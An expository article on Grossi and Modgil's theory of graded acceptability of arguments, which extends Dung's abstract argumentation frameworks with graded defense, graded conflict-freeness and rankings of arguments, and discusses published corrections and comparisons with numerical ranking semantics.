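# Grossi and Modgil's theory of graded acceptability of arguments

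## Acceptable arguments in Dung's theory, and what it leaves out

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence and logic that studies how to decide which arguments to accept when some of them conflict. Most work in the field starts from a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. In Dung's theory, an argument is acceptable when the arguments already accepted counter every attack on it. Graded acceptability generalizes that idea by counting an argument's attackers and the counter-attackers each of them faces, so that one can assess how good a defense is as well as whether there is one.

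Davide Grossi and Sanjay Modgil developed the theory of graded acceptability. Grossi is professor of collective decision making and computation at the University of Groningen and also teaches at the University of Amsterdam. Modgil is Reader in Artificial Intelligence at King's College London, where he has worked on ASPIC+, a model for building arguments out of logical premises and rules. They presented parts of the theory at seminars in Japan and London in late 2013. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments* (2015) then set out the theory on pages 868–874 of the proceedings of IJCAI, the main international conference on artificial intelligence, but omitted the proofs for lack of space. A much longer version includes the proofs, adds a separate grade for conflict inside a set of arguments, and compares the theory with its rivals. Grossi and Modgil circulated it as a preprint in November 2018,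 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in volume 275 as *On the graded acceptability of arguments in abstract and instantiated argumentation* (2019).

### Frameworks, attack and defense

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) wanted to formalize the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His first example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I blames A's government for blocking negotiations by not recognizing I's government. A replies that I's government does not recognize A's either. I then says that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. I wins if the exchange stops there.

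To analyze the quarrel, Dung ignored the premises and conclusions of the arguments. He recorded only that there are three arguments, i₁, a and i₂, that i₁ and a attack each other, and that i₂ attacks a. In general, an *argumentation framework* is a set A of arguments together with an attack relation on A. One can draw it as a directed graph, with an arrow x → y wherever x attacks y.

Two smaller frameworks will be useful: the chain c → b → a, in which c attacks b and b attacks a, and a pair of arguments, p and q, that attack each other. Dung illustrates the pair with the "Nixon diamond", a stock example from the logic of default reasoning. Here p is the argument that Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and q is the argument that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker.

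A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member, itself included. A set X *defends* an argument x if, for every attacker of x, some member of X attacks that attacker. Grossi and Modgil express both ideas through two functions, each of which takes a set X of arguments and returns another:

d(X) = { x ∈ A : for every y ∈ A, if y → x, then z → y for some z ∈ X }

n(X) = { x ∈ A : there is no z ∈ X with z → x }

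The first, the *defense function* d, returns every argument that X defends. The second, the *neutrality function* n, returns every argument that X does not attack. Grossi and Modgil trace the neutrality function to the philosopher John Pollock's 1987 work on defeasible reasoning, whose conclusions later information can overturn. In the chain, n({c}) = {a, c} because c attacks only b. The defense function gives the same set, d({c}) = {a, c}, because c attacks b, the only attacker of a.

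For every set of arguments X, d(X) = n(n(X)). If an argument x is in n(n(X)), then no member of n(X) attacks x, so every attacker of x lies outside n(X). The arguments outside n(X) are exactly those that X attacks, so X attacks every attacker of x, which means that X defends x. The same steps in reverse show that every argument X defends is in n(n(X)). Dung had already proved this identity as a lemma, to show that Pollock's system was a special case of his own. It matters more for Grossi and Modgil because it means that defense is neutrality applied twice, so a change to one notion carries over to the other.

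Adding arguments to X never shrinks the set of arguments it defends and never enlarges the set it leaves unattacked.

Dung's main definitions fit in a short table. A *semantics* is a rule that picks out the sets of arguments one may accept together, and those sets are its *extensions*.

| A set X is | if and only if | in words |
|---|---|---|
| conflict-free | X ⊆ n(X) | no member attacks a member |
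| admissible | X ⊆ n(X) and X ⊆ d(X) | X is conflict-free and defends all its members |
| a complete extension | X ⊆ n(X) and X = d(X) | X is admissible and contains everything it defends |
| the grounded extension | X is the smallest complete extension | every complete extension contains X |
| a preferred extension | X is a maximal complete extension | no larger complete extension contains X |
| a stable extension | X = n(X) | X attacks everything outside itself and nothing inside |

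Dung worded some definitions differently. For example, he defined a preferred extension as a maximal admissible set, and the grounded extension as the least fixed point of d, where a fixed point is a set that d returns unchanged. He proved the results that make the two presentations equivalent.

### Working out the extensions

One finds the grounded extension of the chain c → b → a by starting from the empty set and applying d until the set stops changing.

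1. d(∅) = {c}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend only arguments that need no defense. Only c has no attackers.
2. d({c}) = {a, c}. The set now contains c, which attacks b, the sole attacker of a.
3. d({a, c}) = {a, c}. The argument b stays out, because nothing attacks c.

So the grounded extension is {a, c}. The attack by c has *reinstated* a. Since n({a, c}) is also {a, c}, this set is stable too, and it is the only preferred extension. This follows from Dung's proof that a framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, whenever attacks cannot be traced backwards forever.

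The pair p and q is different because tracing attacks backwards from either argument never ends. Here d(∅) = ∅, so the grounded extension is empty and a cautious reasoner concludes nothing about Nixon. But d({p}) = n({p}) = {p}, and the same holds for q. Each argument defends itself by attacking its attacker, and {p} and {q} are both preferred and stable. The definitions need two conditions because a set can defend all its members and still contain conflicts. For example, d({p, q}) = {p, q}, but n({p, q}) = ∅ because each member is attacked by the other.

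Dung's quarrel combines the two patterns. Its first two arguments attack each other, and i₂, which nothing attacks, defends i₁ by attacking its attacker. So d(∅) = {i₂} and d({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, where the process stops.

By Dung's "Fundamental Lemma", if S is admissible and defends x, then S together with x is still admissible. Repeated use of d therefore never brings in an argument that conflicts with one already there. Suppose a member of S attacked x. Because S defends x, S would attack that member, and so would not be conflict-free. Suppose instead that x attacked a member of S. Then S, which defends its members, would attack x, and the first case would apply. The same reasoning covers an x that attacks itself. The proof assumes that one undefended attack is enough to exclude an argument and one counter-attack is enough to answer an attack, so it needs reworking once either number can vary.

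If a framework is *finitary*, meaning that each argument has finitely many attackers, the union of ∅, d(∅), d(d(∅)) and so on is the grounded extension, even when there are infinitely many arguments. Grossi and Modgil extended this result by showing that the same procedure, started from any admissible set, yields the smallest complete extension that contains it. They interpret this as an agent taking up a position and then adding whatever the position can defend.

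Stable extensions need not exist. There is none for a single argument that attacks itself, or for a cycle of three arguments in which each attacks the next. Dung rejected the view, held by many logicians, that such a failure is a sign of a mistake in the underlying set of beliefs. He gave the example of a matchmaking problem in which three people form a circle and each loves the next. No stable arrangement of marriages exists for them, but the description of their situation contains no error. Preferred extensions always exist, though in such cases the only one may be empty.

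### A small number of statuses

When there are several extensions, the status of an argument depends on how many of them contain it. An argument is *sceptically justified* under a semantics if it belongs to all the extensions, and *credulously justified* if it belongs to at least one. In the chain, a and c are sceptically justified under the preferred semantics because they belong to every preferred extension, while b belongs to none and is neither. The arguments p and q each belong to one of two preferred extensions, so they are credulously but not sceptically justified.

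Grossi and Modgil object that this is too coarse, as others had before them. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex's *Graduality in Argumentation* (2005) set out to divide arguments into more classes than the usual "selected" and "non-selected". In 2010 Wu and Caminada distinguished six statuses by combining Dung's own notions, for instance by asking whether any admissible set attacks the argument. But the number of statuses is still fixed, and an argument's status does not depend on how many attackers or defenders it has.

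Dung's theory can give two arguments the same status even when one has more attackers than the other. A debate about vaccination illustrates this, in a retrospective that adds "25 years later" to the title of Dung's paper. Argument A is for vaccination programs, because they save lives. Argument B is against them, because independent sources report serious side effects. Argument C is that medical organizations find those sources unreliable, and argument D is that the independent sources find the medical organizations unreliable because of conflicts of interest. A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C also attacks B. The preferred extensions are {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. Each argument belongs to at least one of these but none belongs to all three, so all four have the same status, even though B has two attackers and A has only one.

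In their 2015 paper, Grossi and Modgil consider an argument for a criminal suspect's guilt, built from two smaller arguments, one that the suspect had a motive and one that the suspect had the opportunity. A counter-argument to either part attacks the whole argument. Intuitively, the case for guilt is weaker when both parts face counter-arguments than when only one does. In Dung's theory, one unanswered attack is enough to reject the argument, so a second makes no difference.

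The longer version reverses the example, starting from the presumption of innocence, I. The argument for guilt, G, attacks I. An alibi, I₁, attacks the part of G about opportunity, and a further argument, I₂, may attack the part about motive. With the alibi alone, the framework is the chain I₁ → G → I, and the grounded extension contains I. Adding I₂ improves the defense of I, but I is still simply in the grounded extension, as it was before.

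How serious the complaint is depends on what the verdict is used for. The grounded extension is enough for someone who only wants to know which conclusions are safe to draw by default. But a person who has to act on one of several preferred extensions needs a reason to choose between them, and Dung's theory doesn't provide one.

### Information in the graph and outside it

The usual remedy has been to add information to the framework. Some systems add *preferences* between arguments, so that an attack on a stronger argument by a weaker one fails. Others put a *weight* on each attack and tolerate conflict inside an extension as long as the total weight of the attacks there stays within a set budget. In other systems, users vote on arguments or the modeler assigns probabilities. All this information comes from outside the graph (Grossi and Modgil call it "exogenous"), so somebody has to supply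 it.

The number of attacks on an argument, by contrast, can be counted from the framework itself. Grossi and Modgil use only information of this kind. Earlier researchers had also done so, mostly by computing a numerical strength for each argument from the strengths of its attackers. Grossi and Modgil instead keep Dung's extensions and loosen or tighten the conditions that define them.

The restriction leaves some conflicts undecided. In the Nixon example, p and q have one attacker each, and each is its own only defender. Swapping their names leaves the graph unchanged, so counting attackers and defenders cannot favor one over the other. Only a preference from outside the graph can decide between them. Counting can help only where the graph is asymmetric, as in the vaccination debate.

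Two principles guide the counting. In the 2015 paper Grossi and Modgil label them A1 and A2:

- **A1.** Other things equal, having fewer attackers is better than having more.
- **A2.** Other things equal, having more defenders is better than having fewer.

Grossi and Modgil derive the second principle from the first. In the chain c → b → a, suppose another unattacked argument, c′, also attacks b. By A1, b is then weaker than before. Since a weaker attacker does less damage, a is stronger with both c and c′ defending it than with c alone. Defenders therefore help an argument by weakening its particular attackers. An argument without attackers ranks at the top, even though it has no defenders.

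Dung's theory agrees with both principles at the extremes. An argument with no attackers belongs to every extension, and one that has attackers but no defenders belongs to none. The principles add distinctions between these extremes, but because they apply only when other things are equal, they do not settle how to compare an argument that has fewer attackers with one that has more defenders against each attacker.

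A1 is also open to dispute. Grossi and Modgil themselves point out that a scientific theory gains credibility by surviving attempts to refute it, so in some fields one might want to rank an accepted argument higher for having had more attackers. But they also cite a 2010 experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, whose subjects had more confidence in a claim when its argument had no attackers than when the argument had been attacked and then successfully defended. This result fits A1, at least for ordinary reasoners, but gives no direct evidence that a second or third attacker makes a further difference.

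## Graded defense, graded conflict and when graded extensions exist

In Dung's definitions of neutrality and defense, a single attack or counter-attack is always enough. Grossi and Modgil replace that fixed threshold of one with positive whole numbers ℓ, m and n:

nₗ(X) = { x ∈ A : fewer than ℓ members of X attack x }

dₘₙ(X) = { x ∈ A : x has fewer than m attackers that fewer than n members of X attack }

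The letter n denotes the neutrality function when it comes before a set in brackets, and a number elsewhere.

Graded defense has two parameters, m and n. An attacker of x is *unanswered* if fewer than n members of X attack it. X defends x at grade mn if x has fewer than m unanswered attackers. When m = n = 1, X must attack every attacker of x at least once, which is Dung's notion of defense. Likewise, n₁ is Dung's neutrality function.

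In the graded setting, the identity d(X) = n(n(X)) becomes dₘₙ(X) = nₘ(nₙ(X)). The set nₙ(X) contains the arguments that fewer than n members of X attack, so it includes every attacker that X leaves unanswered. Applying nₘ to this set gives the arguments that fewer than m of its members attack. As before, enlarging X can only shrink nₙ(X) and enlarge dₘₙ(X).

### Tighter, looser and incomparable standards

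Raising m loosens the standard of defense, because an argument with at most one unanswered attacker also has at most two. Raising n tightens it, because an attacker with at least two counter-attackers also has at least one, but not the other way round.

The chain c → b → a shows both effects. At grade 12 (m = 1, n = 2), the set {c} defends only c. It no longer defends a, because b has only one counter-attacker and the standard requires two. At grade 21 (m = 2, n = 1), every set, even the empty set, defends all three arguments, because each has at most one attacker and the standard allows one attacker without a counter-attack.

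Grade mn is at least as strong as grade st when m ≤ s and n ≥ t, so any set that defends an argument at grade mn also defends it at grade st. If one grade has both the higher m and the higher n, as with grades 11 and 22, neither is stronger. An argument whose only attacker is itself unattacked is defended at grade 22, which allows one unanswered attacker, but not at grade 11. An argument with two attackers, each countered once, is defended at grade 11 but not at grade 22, where answering an attacker takes two counter-attacks and both attackers therefore go unanswered.

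Grossi and Modgil find this incomparability intuitive. One could remove it by giving priority to either m or n, but they don't develop that option, and their two guiding principles don't determine which number should come first.

Grossi and Modgil's main illustration uses four arguments. Nothing attacks the counter-attackers, so Dung's theory accepts all four without distinction. The table gives the lowest m at which the counter-attackers defend each argument, for different values of n.

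| Argument | Attackers | Counter-attacks on each | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a3 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| a4 | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The column for n = 1 contains Dung's verdict, in which all four arguments do equally well. At n = 2, a1 and a2 separate because only the attacker of a2 has two counter-attackers. Once n exceeds the number of counter-attacks on every attacker, all attackers count as unanswered and only their number matters.

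At grade 22, a4 passes with one unanswered attacker, while a3 fails with two. At grade 33, a3 passes because the standard now allows its two unanswered attackers, but a4 now has three and fails. The results reverse because a3 has fewer attackers, while a4 has better answers to most of its attackers.

### Extensions with three grades

The number ℓ relaxes Dung's other condition on extensions, the absence of internal conflict. A set is conflict-free at grade ℓ if no member has ℓ or more attackers inside the set. Combining this with graded defense gives a graded version of each of Dung's extensions:

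| A set X is | if and only if |
|---|---|
| ℓ-conflict-free | X ⊆ nₗ(X) |
| ℓmn-admissible | X ⊆ nₗ(X) and X ⊆ dₘₙ(X) |
| an ℓmn-complete extension | X ⊆ nₗ(X) and X = dₘₙ(X) |
| the ℓmn-grounded extension | X is the smallest ℓmn-complete extension |
| an ℓmn-preferred extension | X is a maximal ℓmn-complete extension |
| an ℓmn-stable extension | X = nₙ(X) = nₘ(X) and X ⊆ nₗ(X) |

Setting all three numbers to 1 returns Dung's extensions.

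Grossi and Modgil argue that accepting an argument together with one of its attackers can be reasonable, though it may look contradictory. No single argument is a definitive ground for its claim, they say, so one attacker may not be enough to rule out what it attacks. They compare this to paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not make everything follow. The number ℓ limits the attacks on each member of a set separately, whereas the budgets for weighted attacks cap the set's total conflict. A large set can therefore contain a great deal of conflict under ℓ, as long as no member is attacked too many times.

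The 2015 paper had only two numbers, m and n. Grossi and Modgil used m to limit both the unanswered attackers that defense allows and the attackers allowed inside a set, which amounts to fixing ℓ = m. A 21-complete extension in that paper is therefore a 221-complete extension in the article. Separating ℓ from m makes it possible to tolerate conflict without changing the standard of defense. In the Nixon example, {p, q} failed to be an extension only because p and q conflict, and it becomes one when ℓ = 2 and m = n = 1.

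### When a graded extension exists

Dung's grounded extension always exists, but its graded counterpart may not, because dₘₙ can bring in arguments that conflict more than ℓ allows. Grossi and Modgil show that the ℓmn-grounded extension exists whenever the framework is finitary, n ≥ m and ℓ ≥ m. Its construction is the same as before, with dₘₙ in place of d.

The graph of a4 gives an example at ℓ = m = n = 2.

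1. The empty set defends every argument with at most one attacker. These are the unattacked counter-attackers and the one attacker of a4 that faces a single counter-attack.
2. The resulting set also defends a4, because it attacks two of a4's three attackers twice each and so leaves only one unanswered.
3. Nothing more enters. Each of the two remaining attackers of a4 has two unattacked attackers, which is one too many.

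The 222-grounded extension therefore contains both a4 and its least-countered attacker. Setting ℓ = 2 permits this because only one argument in the set attacks a4.

The condition on the numbers ensures that the iteration preserves conflict-freeness at grade m. Suppose a stage S is conflict-free at grade m, but the next stage, dₘₙ(S), is not. Then some x in dₘₙ(S) has at least m attackers in dₘₙ(S).

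1. Since S defends x, fewer than m attackers of x are unanswered. So at least one of these m attackers, y, has n or more attackers in S.
2. Since S also defends y, fewer than m attackers of y are unanswered. But y has at least n attackers in S, and n ≥ m, so one of them, z, itself has n or more attackers in S.
3. Now z is a member of S with at least n attackers in S. Since n ≥ m, S was not conflict-free at grade m after all.

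The empty set is conflict-free at every grade, so every stage built from it is conflict-free at grade m, and also at grade ℓ if ℓ ≥ m. This result replaces Dung's Fundamental Lemma in the graded setting.

When the condition fails, whether a graded extension exists depends on the graph. Take ℓ = m = 2 and n = 1 in the graph of a3. Each of a3's two attackers has only one attacker, so the empty set defends both of them, along with their unattacked counter-attackers. The next step adds a3, since both its attackers are now counter-attacked. The set then contains a3 and two arguments that attack it, which ℓ = 2 does not allow. No other set is a 221-complete extension either, because any such extension would have to contain the two unattacked arguments, and those two alone defend everything in the graph at grade 21.

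In a cycle of three arguments, each attacking the next, the set of all three is a 221-complete extension. Each argument has only one attacker, so the empty set defends all three, and ℓ = 2 allows one attack on each argument from inside the set. Dung's theory accepts none of the three arguments. Grossi and Modgil also call the set 221-stable in their preprint, but it does not satisfy their definition because a stable extension with n = 1 cannot contain any internal attacks. The set is stable at ℓ = m = n = 2.

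The requirement ℓ ≥ m is needed because a framework may otherwise have no complete extension. Suppose c attacks b and there is nothing else in the framework. With ℓ = 1 and m = n = 2, the empty set defends both arguments, but ℓ = 1 forbids accepting them together, so no complete extension exists.

The existence result assumes n ≥ m, so it covers standards of defense stricter than Dung's and some incomparable with his, but none that are strictly looser, since those have n = 1 and m ≥ 2. For looser standards, one has to check whether extensions exist in the particular framework.

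### The correction to Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of the journal article states that, under the same condition on the numbers, one can start from any ℓmn-admissible set, not just the empty set, and obtain the smallest ℓmn-complete extension that contains it. Tan, Zhu and Zhang (2020), in *More on extension-based semantics of argumentation*, showed that this is false.

The error is in the proof's use of the lemma about conflict. The lemma assumes a starting set that is conflict-free at grade m, while the theorem requires only conflict-freeness at grade ℓ. When ℓ is greater than m, the starting set may contain more conflict than the lemma allows. In Tan and colleagues' counterexample, ℓ = 3 and m = n = 2. Five of the six arguments form an admissible set, and the iteration adds the sixth, which three of the five attack.

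Three arguments are enough to produce the same failure. Let z and w attack each other, and let both attack x. Take ℓ = 2 and m = n = 1, so that only the limit on conflict differs from Dung's.

- The set {z, w} is admissible. Each member has one attacker inside the set, which ℓ = 2 allows, and each attacks its own attacker.
- The set also defends x, because w attacks z and z attacks w. The iteration therefore adds x.
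- Now x has two attackers inside the set, which ℓ = 2 forbids.

Any complete extension containing z and w would also have to contain x, so no complete extension contains both. In Dung's theory, the maximal admissible sets are the same as the maximal complete extensions, and either can be used to define preferred extensions. They differ in this example, where {z, w} is a maximal admissible set but the maximal complete extensions are {z} and {w}. Which sets count as preferred therefore depends on the definition.

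Tan and colleagues repair the lemma by requiring n ≥ ℓ ≥ m. The three-step proof above then works with ℓ in place of m as the measure of conflict. Some x has ℓ attackers in the next stage, and since ℓ ≥ m, at least one of them has n attackers in S. The last step finds a member of S with n attackers in S, which contradicts conflict-freeness at grade ℓ only if n ≥ ℓ. Further counterexamples show that the requirement cannot be weakened for frameworks in general.

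Theorem 2 holds for every admissible starting set if n ≥ ℓ ≥ m. If we assume only n ≥ m and ℓ ≥ m, it holds for starting sets inside the grounded extension, and the iteration then ends at the grounded extension. The original theorem is also correct for any framework in which attacks cannot be traced backwards forever. This condition excludes cycles such as the one between z and w.

The error does not affect the construction from the empty set, since the empty set meets the lemma's assumption whatever ℓ is. It also does not affect the 2015 paper's version of Theorem 2, which has no separate third parameter, so ℓ = m and the gap between the two grades cannot arise.

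Tan and colleagues found that two further claims in the article fail. One is that if paths of attacks lead from an admissible set to every argument in the framework, the iteration from that set ends in a preferred extension. This claim fails even under their repaired condition, and they give a counterexample with ℓ = m = n = 2.

The claim fails even for Dung's own notions. Let p and q attack each other, let q attack r, and let r and s attack each other. Paths of attacks from p reach every argument, including p itself. But {p} defends only p, so the iteration stops there without settling the status of r, although {p, r} is a larger complete extension. The corrected result instead requires that no path of attacks among the arguments left outside the final set can be followed backwards forever.

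The other false claim is that every ℓmn-stable extension is ℓmn-preferred. In the Nixon pair with ℓ = 2 and m = n = 1, {p} is stable but not preferred, because the larger set {p, q} is complete. The claim holds if ℓ ≤ m or ℓ ≤ n.

The false claims about preferred and stable extensions are Facts 10 and 12 in the journal article and Facts 8 and 10 in the 2018 preprint. The introduction to the correction also lists the journal's Fact 11 as false, apparently by mistake. Fact 11 gives the condition under which the iteration ends in a stable extension, and Tan and colleagues later prove it without assuming n ≥ m.

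For finitary frameworks, n ≥ m and ℓ ≥ m still guarantee at least one preferred extension, meaning a maximal complete extension. If some arguments have infinitely many attackers, Tan and colleagues prove existence only for n ≥ ℓ ≥ m. They leave the case ℓ > n open and suspect that some frameworks then have no preferred extension.

Grossi and Modgil also show that, for any framework and any choice of ℓ, m and n, an ℓmn-complete extension exists if and only if the set reached by iterating from the empty set is conflict-free at grade ℓ. The condition is necessary because every ℓmn-complete extension contains that set, and removing arguments from a set never adds conflict. In a finite framework, one can check the condition by running the iteration until it stops and counting the attacks on each member from within the set.

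## Ranking arguments by the standards they meet

Each grade sets a standard that an argument either passes or fails. Degrees of justification emerge only from comparing arguments across all the grades. An argument a is at least as justified as an argument b if a passes every standard that b passes. It ranks strictly above b if it also passes a standard that b fails. If each passes a standard that the other fails, the two are incomparable.

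### Relative to a set, or under a semantics

Grossi and Modgil give two versions of this ranking. Their "contextual" version starts from a chosen set X and applies the graded defense function to it repeatedly. Write d*ₘₙ(X) for the union of X, dₘₙ(X), dₘₙ(dₘₙ(X)) and so on. Then:

a ⪰ b relative to X if and only if, for all m and n, b ∈ d*ₘₙ(X) implies a ∈ d*ₘₙ(X)

Their "absolute" version replaces the starting set with a semantics S, such as grounded or preferred:

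a ⪰ b under S if and only if, for all ℓ, m and n, a belongs to every ℓmn-extension of type S whenever b does

The contextual version measures how well a particular position supports an argument, while the absolute version measures how the argument fares in the whole framework and also depends on ℓ, the limit on internal conflict.

The two versions agree when X is empty and S is the grounded semantics, because iterating from the empty set constructs the grounded extension. Grossi and Modgil state this for grades with n ≥ m and ℓ ≥ m, so both rankings must use only those grades for the agreement to hold. Suppose x and y have three attackers each. Two of x's attackers are each attacked by one unattacked argument, and the other attackers of x and y are unattacked. Then x passes and y fails at grade 21 (m = 2, n = 1), but no grade with n ≥ m separates them.

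The ranking of a1 to a4 follows from the table of the lowest m each argument needs. One argument ranks above another if its lowest m is never higher and is lower for some n. Unattacked arguments rank first, followed by a2, then a1, and then a3 and a4, which are incomparable with each other.

The ranking also separates arguments that are all rejected under Dung's theory. An argument with one unattacked attacker ranks above an argument with two unattacked attackers. But accepted arguments do not always rank above rejected ones. The sole attacker of a1 is outside Dung's grounded extension, but this attacker passes grade 22 because it has only one attacker itself. The accepted argument a3 passes grade 11 but fails grade 22, so the two are incomparable. In the grounded ranking, a rejected argument can never rank strictly above an accepted one, because only accepted arguments pass grade 11.

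### Choosing between rival extensions

Grossi and Modgil use the ranking to choose between preferred extensions without outside preferences. In their example of seven arguments, a and b attack each other, and the other attacks are c → a, d → c, e → b, f → e and g → e.

Dung's theory gives two preferred extensions, {a, d, f, g} and {b, d, f, g}, which leaves open whether to accept a or b. Both have two attackers, but f and g both attack e, which attacks b, while only d attacks c, which attacks a.

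At grade 222, the iteration from the empty set runs as follows.

1. The empty set defends every argument with at most one attacker, which gives {c, d, f, g}.
2. This set defends b, because f and g both attack e and only a is left unanswered. It does not defend a. Nothing in the set attacks b, and only d attacks c, so both of a's attackers are unanswered.
3. The set {b, c, d, f, g} defends exactly its own members, and the iteration stops.

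The result is the 222-grounded extension. It is also the only 222-preferred extension, because a could enter only together with e, and the unattacked f and g always keep e out at this grade. (In a footnote to their preprint, Grossi and Modgil describe the 222-preferred extension as the second of Dung's extensions with a added. The added argument is in fact c.)

So b passes grade 222 and a fails it. Checking the other grades shows that b passes every standard that a passes, as Grossi and Modgil say, and that the two differ only when both defense numbers, m and n, are 2. The preference for b depends on g, because without g the graph would be symmetric and a and b would tie. In Dung's theory g is redundant, since f alone is enough to defeat e.

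In the 2015 paper, Grossi and Modgil reached the same ranking through grade 12, at which they mistakenly took {b, d, f, g} to be admissible. At n = 2 every attacker of b, including a, needs two counter-attackers in the set, but b is the only member that attacks a. The other attacker of a is c, which d excludes at m = 1. The only complete extension at grade 12 is {d, f, g}, which contains neither a nor b. The ranking of b above a is still correct, but it follows from grade 222.

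### Comparison with numerical strengths

Most other rankings of arguments start from a gradual semantics, which gives each argument a degree of strength. One of the earliest is the categoriser, which Besnard and Hunter introduced in 2001 for trees of arguments built from logical premises:

v(a) = 1 / (1 + the sum of v(b) over all attackers b of a)

The categoriser gives an unattacked argument the value 1, and a strong attacker lowers an argument's value more than a weak one does. Pu and colleagues proved in 2014 that the categoriser's equations have exactly one solution in any framework, even one with cycles. In the seven-argument example, b has a value of about 0.55 and a about 0.49, so the categoriser ranks b above a, as the graded ranking does.

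| Argument | Values of its attackers | Categoriser value | Place in the graded ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 1/3 | 0.75 | above a1 |
| a1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | above a3 and a4 |
| a3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 | incomparable with a4 |
| a4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.46 | incomparable with a3 |

The two methods differ only over a3 and a4. The categoriser adds up the attackers' values, which come to 1 for a3 and 7/6 for a4, so a3 scores slightly higher. Its formula fixes how many weak attackers are as bad as one strong attacker, which Grossi and Modgil's two principles do not.

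Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex's method reverses the order. It counts the paths of attack that lead to an argument from unattacked arguments. Odd-length paths count against the argument and even-length paths count in its favor. No odd path leads to a3 or a4, but two even paths lead to a3 and five to a4, so a4 ranks higher. This disagreement gives some support for leaving the pair undecided, since the ranking depends on choices that go beyond A1 and A2.

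In other cases, the graded ranking does place one argument above another. Suppose b has two attackers, one unattacked and the other attacked by one unattacked argument, while b′ has a single attacker, which is unattacked. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex rank b higher because it has some defense. The graded ranking places b′ higher, since both pass grade 21 but only b′ passes grade 22. Grossi and Modgil argue that b suffers the same unanswered attack as b′ plus a further attack, and that even an answered attack leaves an argument weaker than no attack.

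Numerical scores can also look more precise than they are. Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical and Axiomatic Comparison of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, point out that most such scores make sense only when compared with each other. A categoriser value of 0.50 is not a probability, and the gap between 0.50 and 0.46 has no obvious meaning beyond showing which argument ranks higher.

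### Which postulates the ranking satisfies

Researchers also compare rankings through postulates, which are general conditions that a ranking might be expected to meet. Bonzon and colleagues check twelve ranking methods against twenty postulates, not all of which they consider desirable. Some pairs of postulates are inconsistent. For example, no ranking can always favor the argument with fewer attackers and always favor the argument whose strongest attacker is weaker.

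The table covers the postulates that matter most here. Its results for the graded ranking rely on Grossi and Modgil's assumption that n ≥ m and ℓ ≥ m.

| Postulate | What it requires | Graded ranking | Categoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Renaming the arguments changes nothing | yes | yes |
| Independence | Arguments unconnected to a and b do not affect their order | yes | yes |
| Void precedence | Unattacked arguments rank above attacked ones | with conditions | yes |
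| Addition of an attack path | A new line of attack lowers an argument | yes, under grounded semantics | yes |
| Defense precedence | With equal numbers of attackers, some defense beats none | no | yes |
| Strict counter-transitivity | Fewer or weaker attackers mean a higher rank | no | yes |
| Self-contradiction | Self-attacking arguments rank below all others | no | no |
| Totality | Any two arguments are comparable | no | yes |

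Void precedence holds under the grounded and preferred semantics if the framework is finitary. An unattacked argument passes every standard. An attacked argument fails at m = 1 if n exceeds the number of counter-attackers of at least one of its attackers. In an infinite framework there may be no such n, because each attacker may have infinitely many counter-attackers.

The postulate fails under the stable semantics. Suppose b attacks c, and an unconnected argument attacks itself. At any grade with m = 1 or n = 1, the self-attacker rules out any stable extension. At the remaining grades, c's single attacker is not enough to keep c out of a stable extension. So no grade separates b from c, even though nothing attacks b. Without the self-attacker, b would rank strictly above c. The ranking still satisfies independence as Grossi and Modgil define it, because their definition requires only that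 b remain at least as justified as c.

Two short chains show that defense precedence and strict counter-transitivity fail. The first is w → v → u → x and the second is y → z. Both x and z have one attacker, but x has a defender, v, and z has none. The attacker of x is also weaker than the attacker of z, because u is attacked and y is not. Both postulates therefore require x to rank above z.

The graded ranking ties x and z. At m = 1, x could pass only with the help of v, which is not acceptable because the unattacked w attacks it. At m = 2, v is acceptable, but x no longer needs it because one unanswered attacker is allowed. Both x and z therefore pass. The categoriser ranks x higher, giving it 0.60 and z 0.50.

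The same thing happens in longer chains. The graded ranking has only three levels in a chain. The unattacked argument at the start ranks highest, followed by the arguments an even number of steps away from it, and then those an odd number of steps away. The categoriser gives every position a different value. The values start with 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.6 and 0.625 and converge to about 0.618.

### Judging sets instead of single arguments

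Grossi and Modgil attribute these failures to the theory's approach, inherited from Dung, of judging sets of arguments rather than individual ones. A defender helps only if it is itself acceptable at the same standard. The categoriser has no such requirement, so even a badly weakened defender raises the value of the argument it defends.

The contextual ranking can test this explanation. If x and z tie because v must itself be defended, then putting v in the starting set should break the tie. It does at grade 11, where {v} defends x and z is never added, so x ranks above z relative to {v}. Grossi and Modgil find the same effect in a related example when they take the defenders as given. But {v} is not admissible, because it does not defend v against w. The result shows what follows from accepting v and gives no reason to accept it.

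The explanation does not cover every departure from the postulates. It does not account for the failure of totality, since the counter-attackers of a3 and a4 are acceptable at every grade. The two arguments are incomparable only because the standard has two numbers and each argument does better on a different one. The explanation also does not show why self-attacking arguments can rank high. An argument whose only attacker is itself passes grade 22 because it has fewer than two attackers, while an argument with two unattacked attackers fails.

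Grossi and Modgil also use the same explanation for a supposed failure of the property "addition of an attack path". They construct an argument a and a copy, a1, with one more line of attack against it, and they say that no graded grounded extension contains a without a1. This is wrong. If n is higher than the number of attackers of any argument in the graph, no attacker counts as answered, whatever the set contains, and an argument passes exactly when it has fewer than m attackers. Since a has two attackers and a1 has three, a passes at m = 3 and a1 fails.

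The postulate holds for the grounded ranking of any finite framework. If n is high enough and m is one more than the original's number of attackers, the original passes and the copy does not. The copy also never passes a standard with n ≥ m that the original fails. A new attack on the copy can bring other arguments into the grounded extension by helping to answer the copy's attacks on them. But answering the copy takes at least n attackers inside the extension, and when n ≥ m every member of the extension has fewer than m attackers there. So if the copy passes, no argument entered the extension this way, and the original passes too. Bonzon and colleagues correctly list the postulate as satisfied in a proposition, but list it as violated in their summary table.

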